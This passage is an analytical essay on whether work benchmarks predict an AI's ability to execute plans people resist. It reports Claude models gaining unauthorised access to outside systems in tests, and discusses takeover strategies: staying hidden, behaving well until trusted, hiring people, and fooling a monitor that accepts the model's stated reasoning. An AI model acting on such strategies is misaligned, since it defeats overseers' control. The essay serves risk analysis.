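| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending the least, and a model that did nothing might have beaten it. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, including four for a business called Santa Picked Up, and its work is arguably the most promising of the three. But 77 hours is too short to tell, because many sound businesses lose money on advertising in their first week. Nearly all potential customers bought nothing, so the main obstacle was indifference, and the results are better evidence about open-world competence than about how models handle opposition.

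Real tests have so far involved little money. By August 2025, the seven physical vending machines described in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 each, so few professional fraudsters would spend a week trying to rob one. Anthropic's employees attacked Claudius for fun, but an agent that controlled a few million dollars would face more patient attackers. A clean record at a small shop is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent would perform if it controlled much more money.

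None of these businesses faced an adaptive opponent trying to shut it down. Arena rivals respond to prices, and Claudius's customers changed their tricks when the old ones stopped working, but they wanted sales, bargains or amusement. Cybersecurity exercises with a live defending team come closer, because the defenders can notice an intrusion and cut it off while the agent is still working. Running the same agent on the same network with and without defenders would give a cleaner comparison than the vending-machine tests can, since only the opposition would change.

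## What a paid-work score says about a plan that people resist

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) and METR's tasks all measure how often a model succeeds in settings fixed beforehand, whereas an opponent picks a setting because the model is likely to fail in it.

Let p(s) be the agent's chance of success in setting s. A benchmark with n settings estimates the average:

average success = (p(s₁) + p(s₂) + … + p(sₙ)) / n

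An opponent who can bring about any of those settings, and knows the agent's weaknesses, chooses the one with the lowest chance:

opposed success = min p(s)

An agent's lowest success rate across settings can be far below its average. Suppose one agent succeeds nine times in ten in every setting, while another always succeeds in nine settings and always fails in the tenth. Both average 90%, but an opponent can reduce the second agent's success to zero by forcing it into the tenth setting.

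Suppose a plan has ten steps and the agent completes each one 97% of the time when nobody interferes. Opponents can disrupt one step. Nine of the steps would each still succeed 90% of the time if disrupted, but the other would succeed only 10% of the time.

| What opponents do | Calculation | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.97¹⁰ | 74% |
| Disrupt a random step | 0.97⁹ × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) | 62% |
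| Disrupt the weak step | 0.97⁹ × 0.1 | 8% |

If a tester disrupted steps at random, the agent would complete 82% of the disrupted steps, which sounds fairly robust. But an opponent would look for the type of task that would trip up the AI in actual use, and METR warns that a test may not include that type unless its tasks are highly diverse and realistic.

Real opponents rarely know which step is weak. If they have a 50% chance of finding it and otherwise disrupt one of the other nine steps, the plan succeeds 38% of the time.

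The agent can also choose, and might find a plan without the weak step or a target with careless defenders. If it has an 8% chance of success against each of 20 targets, and the results are independent, it has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once. An average over fixed settings can therefore overstate the danger to one well-defended bank while understating the danger to banks in general.

### Staying hidden and trying again

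Making twenty attempts helps only if the first failure doesn't alert the other targets. In ordinary freelance work, the client wants the job to succeed and can ask for corrections, but when people resist a plan, a mistake may lead a bank to freeze the account, and there may be no chance to try again.

Such a plan often also has to stay hidden, and neither GDPval nor the RLI penalizes attracting attention. If each step has a 2% chance of giving the plan away, a ten-step plan stays hidden 82% of the time and a hundred-step plan only 13%. A time horizon doesn't capture this added risk for longer plans, because nobody is trying to catch the agent during the test.

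Some of METR's 16 messiness factors are relevant to resistance, including opponents who exploit weak moves, mistakes that can't be undone, environments that change by themselves, and difficulty telling which effects the agent caused. If a payment fails, for example, the agent may not know whether it mistyped the account number or an investigator stepped in. None of the factors covers staying unnoticed.

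An opponent also adds no more to the messiness score than the lack of a way to check the answer, so METR's average penalty of about 8 percentage points is a poor estimate of how much an opponent lowers the chance of success. In the ten-step example, a well-informed opponent lowers it by 66 percentage points.

### From doing every remote job to overpowering people

Broadly competent AI systems might still be able to carry out a plan that people resist if there were enough of them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes this argument in the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He sets aside whether AI systems would want to fight humanity and asks what would happen if they did. He assumes a system that can do anything a person can do working remotely, and whose copies coordinate with one another.

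Training such a system would take far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations a second for each running copy:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, or roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could do research that lets each computer run more copies. None of them has to be smarter than a skilled person. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

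The argument is strong if AI can do every remote job. Fraud investigators, security engineers and negotiators deal with opponents for a living, so a system that could replace all of them would have shown that it can handle opposition. But perfect scores on GDPval and the RLI would not establish Karnofsky's premise, because neither includes work that depends on talking to people.

Running many copies of a model doesn't remove the weaknesses they share either. On the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, running more copies would probably have produced more failures. If defenders find a step that one copy nearly always fails when they disrupt it, they can disrupt the same step for the other copies. A large number of copies could still search for plans that avoid that step.

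In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve getting AI systems at different companies to work together. Responsible companies could also use their own AI systems to detect and counter hostile ones.

### How much power people hand over

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capability does not necessarily lead to power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining too much power.

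A company can give an agent only the access its task requires, monitor what it does and build in automatic cut-offs. It can also test the agent on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker finds them. A model that could beat today's defenders might therefore fail against defenders who use the same model.

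Catastrophic misalignment is when an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent, with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They exclude military AI from their analysis.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply from the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario, argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The forecasters are mainly concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. These figures show that people may adopt AI before their institutions have decided how to limit it, although consulting a chatbot is very different from giving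 an AI control of a hospital or an army.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky goes further and suggests that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to "do absolutely nothing". It would be helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of much of the economy. Trials on minor decisions wouldn't reveal its intentions, because it would behave well in all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether examining the internals can reveal an aim that the AI has never acted on.

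If an AI might wait for people to give it access, a high paid-work score may help predict how much access they will grant. A company deciding which agent to trust with its payroll, for example, will probably look at how well each one does such work. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* separates threats that come from an AI's own capabilities from those that come from its position in society. GDPval and the RLI are better evidence about whether people would give an AI such a position than about whether it could take one by force.

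The two camps agreed in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) that high benchmark scores don't mean AI can automate the corresponding real work. They expected rare and unusual errors to keep AI out of settings that demand very high reliability until at least 2029. Such errors matter more when an opponent is trying to cause them.

The argument about access is weaker for attacks from outside, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson's essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, he agrees with them that AI will change the labour market slowly, but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological threats. Kapoor and Narayanan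 concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't think this guarantees attackers the advantage. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders could use the same tools, and often used them better because they had deeper access to their own systems. But they also say that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and they want governments to invest in protecting them. An attacker can choose the least protected hospital, so improving the average hospital's defences won't be enough.

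### Why a low score is little comfort

A model that fails most freelance projects might still be able to carry out a dangerous plan, because the plan may need only a few of the skills tested, or skills that the test leaves out. If the RLI's projects were spread evenly over its 23 categories, a model that completed every project in five categories and none in the rest would score about 22%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% on the RLI. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in the company's safety policy. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work.

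The perfect score may be partly due to training data that described older flaws, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws at most three months old. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is well short of 100%, but memory of old flaws can't easily explain a sevenfold increase.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards in the public version, which refuses more advanced requests of this kind. The results show what the model can do, but an ordinary user would have trouble getting it to do the same. They also come from fixed tests, in which the software may be designed to keep attackers out but no defender watches the attempt and responds. The cybersecurity scores are good evidence of a dangerous skill, but they don't show that a plan built on it would survive once people noticed.

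A low paid-work score would be more reassuring if the plan required the skills the model lacked and there were no way around them. For example, a model that can't animate a tree-care advert might still be able to attack a hospital's computers.

### Four incidents on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

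The models had to act in places that no tester had prepared. One needed a phone number to open an account, couldn't find a way to pay for it and looked for a free alternative. Its actions reached 15 outside systems, and it needed only one of them to have a weakness. A service it had misused removed the model's material in less than an hour, but the model still got into a company's database. This is better evidence of open-world competence than anything in GDPval or the RLI, and it shows that ordinary defences can fail against an AI agent.

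The incidents are much weaker evidence about long plans. In each of the seven runs involved, a single copy of a model did roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to avoid oversight. The models therefore didn't have to keep a secret for months, manage other agents or recover after someone discovered the plan. The testers had also left out the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public models.

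The number of incidents can't be turned into a success rate. Anthropic found the first three by searching 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, but we can't tell from that how often a model tried to enter a real system. Willingness matters as well as ability. One model stopped its attack when it realised that the system was real, although it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the episode.

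The earliest incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August, even though the model had made no effort to hide. Actions can evidently go unnoticed for months if nobody is looking for them, but this incident isn't evidence that the model could have evaded an active search.

Anthropic later checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied most closely. Recently built monitors that can stop a run detected them reliably. Another AI monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions.

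These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI can help defenders, but they also show that an AI defender can have a weak step of its own. A monitor with a good average detection rate could still miss most attacks by a model that had learned what kind of explanation the monitor accepts.

### Earning money and hiring people

Paid work could also be part of a harmful plan, since an agent with money can pay others for skills it lacks. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might earn money, rent computers and recruit people to help them, with human allies signing contracts or owning property on their behalf.

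In the ten-step example, suppose the agent hires a specialist who can complete the weak step 90% of the time even when opponents disrupt it. The plan's chance of success against an opponent who targets that step then rises from 8% to 68%. The freelancers whose work appears in the RLI earned an average of about $22 an hour, so hiring someone with a missing skill may not cost much.

The AI still has to earn the money. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the RLI's projects. If it attempted similar jobs at random and spent $150 on each (the budget limit for Fable 5 in July), it would on average lose about $67 per attempt if every job paid the median price of $200, or gain about $111 if every job paid the mean price of $633. It could do better by choosing jobs that suit it, but the RLI doesn't test whether it can find clients. When three models had to find their own customers in Andon Labs' test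 with real businesses, all 15 businesses lost money.

Hiring people creates risks for the plan, because each person might cheat the agent or report it. If ten contractors each have an independent 5% chance of reporting it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Some AI agents have also chosen badly whom to pay. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 sent large sums to fraudulent wholesalers.

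Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But a contractor who gets a fair price for an apparently harmless job is acting in their own interest. The researchers note that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, and a freelancer who sees only one part of a project may lack it too.

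GDPval and the RLI test the AI as a worker, so they provide no direct evidence of how well it would choose, pay and supervise other people. An agent could score badly on both and still hire someone competent to do the work, or score well and hire someone who reports it to the police.
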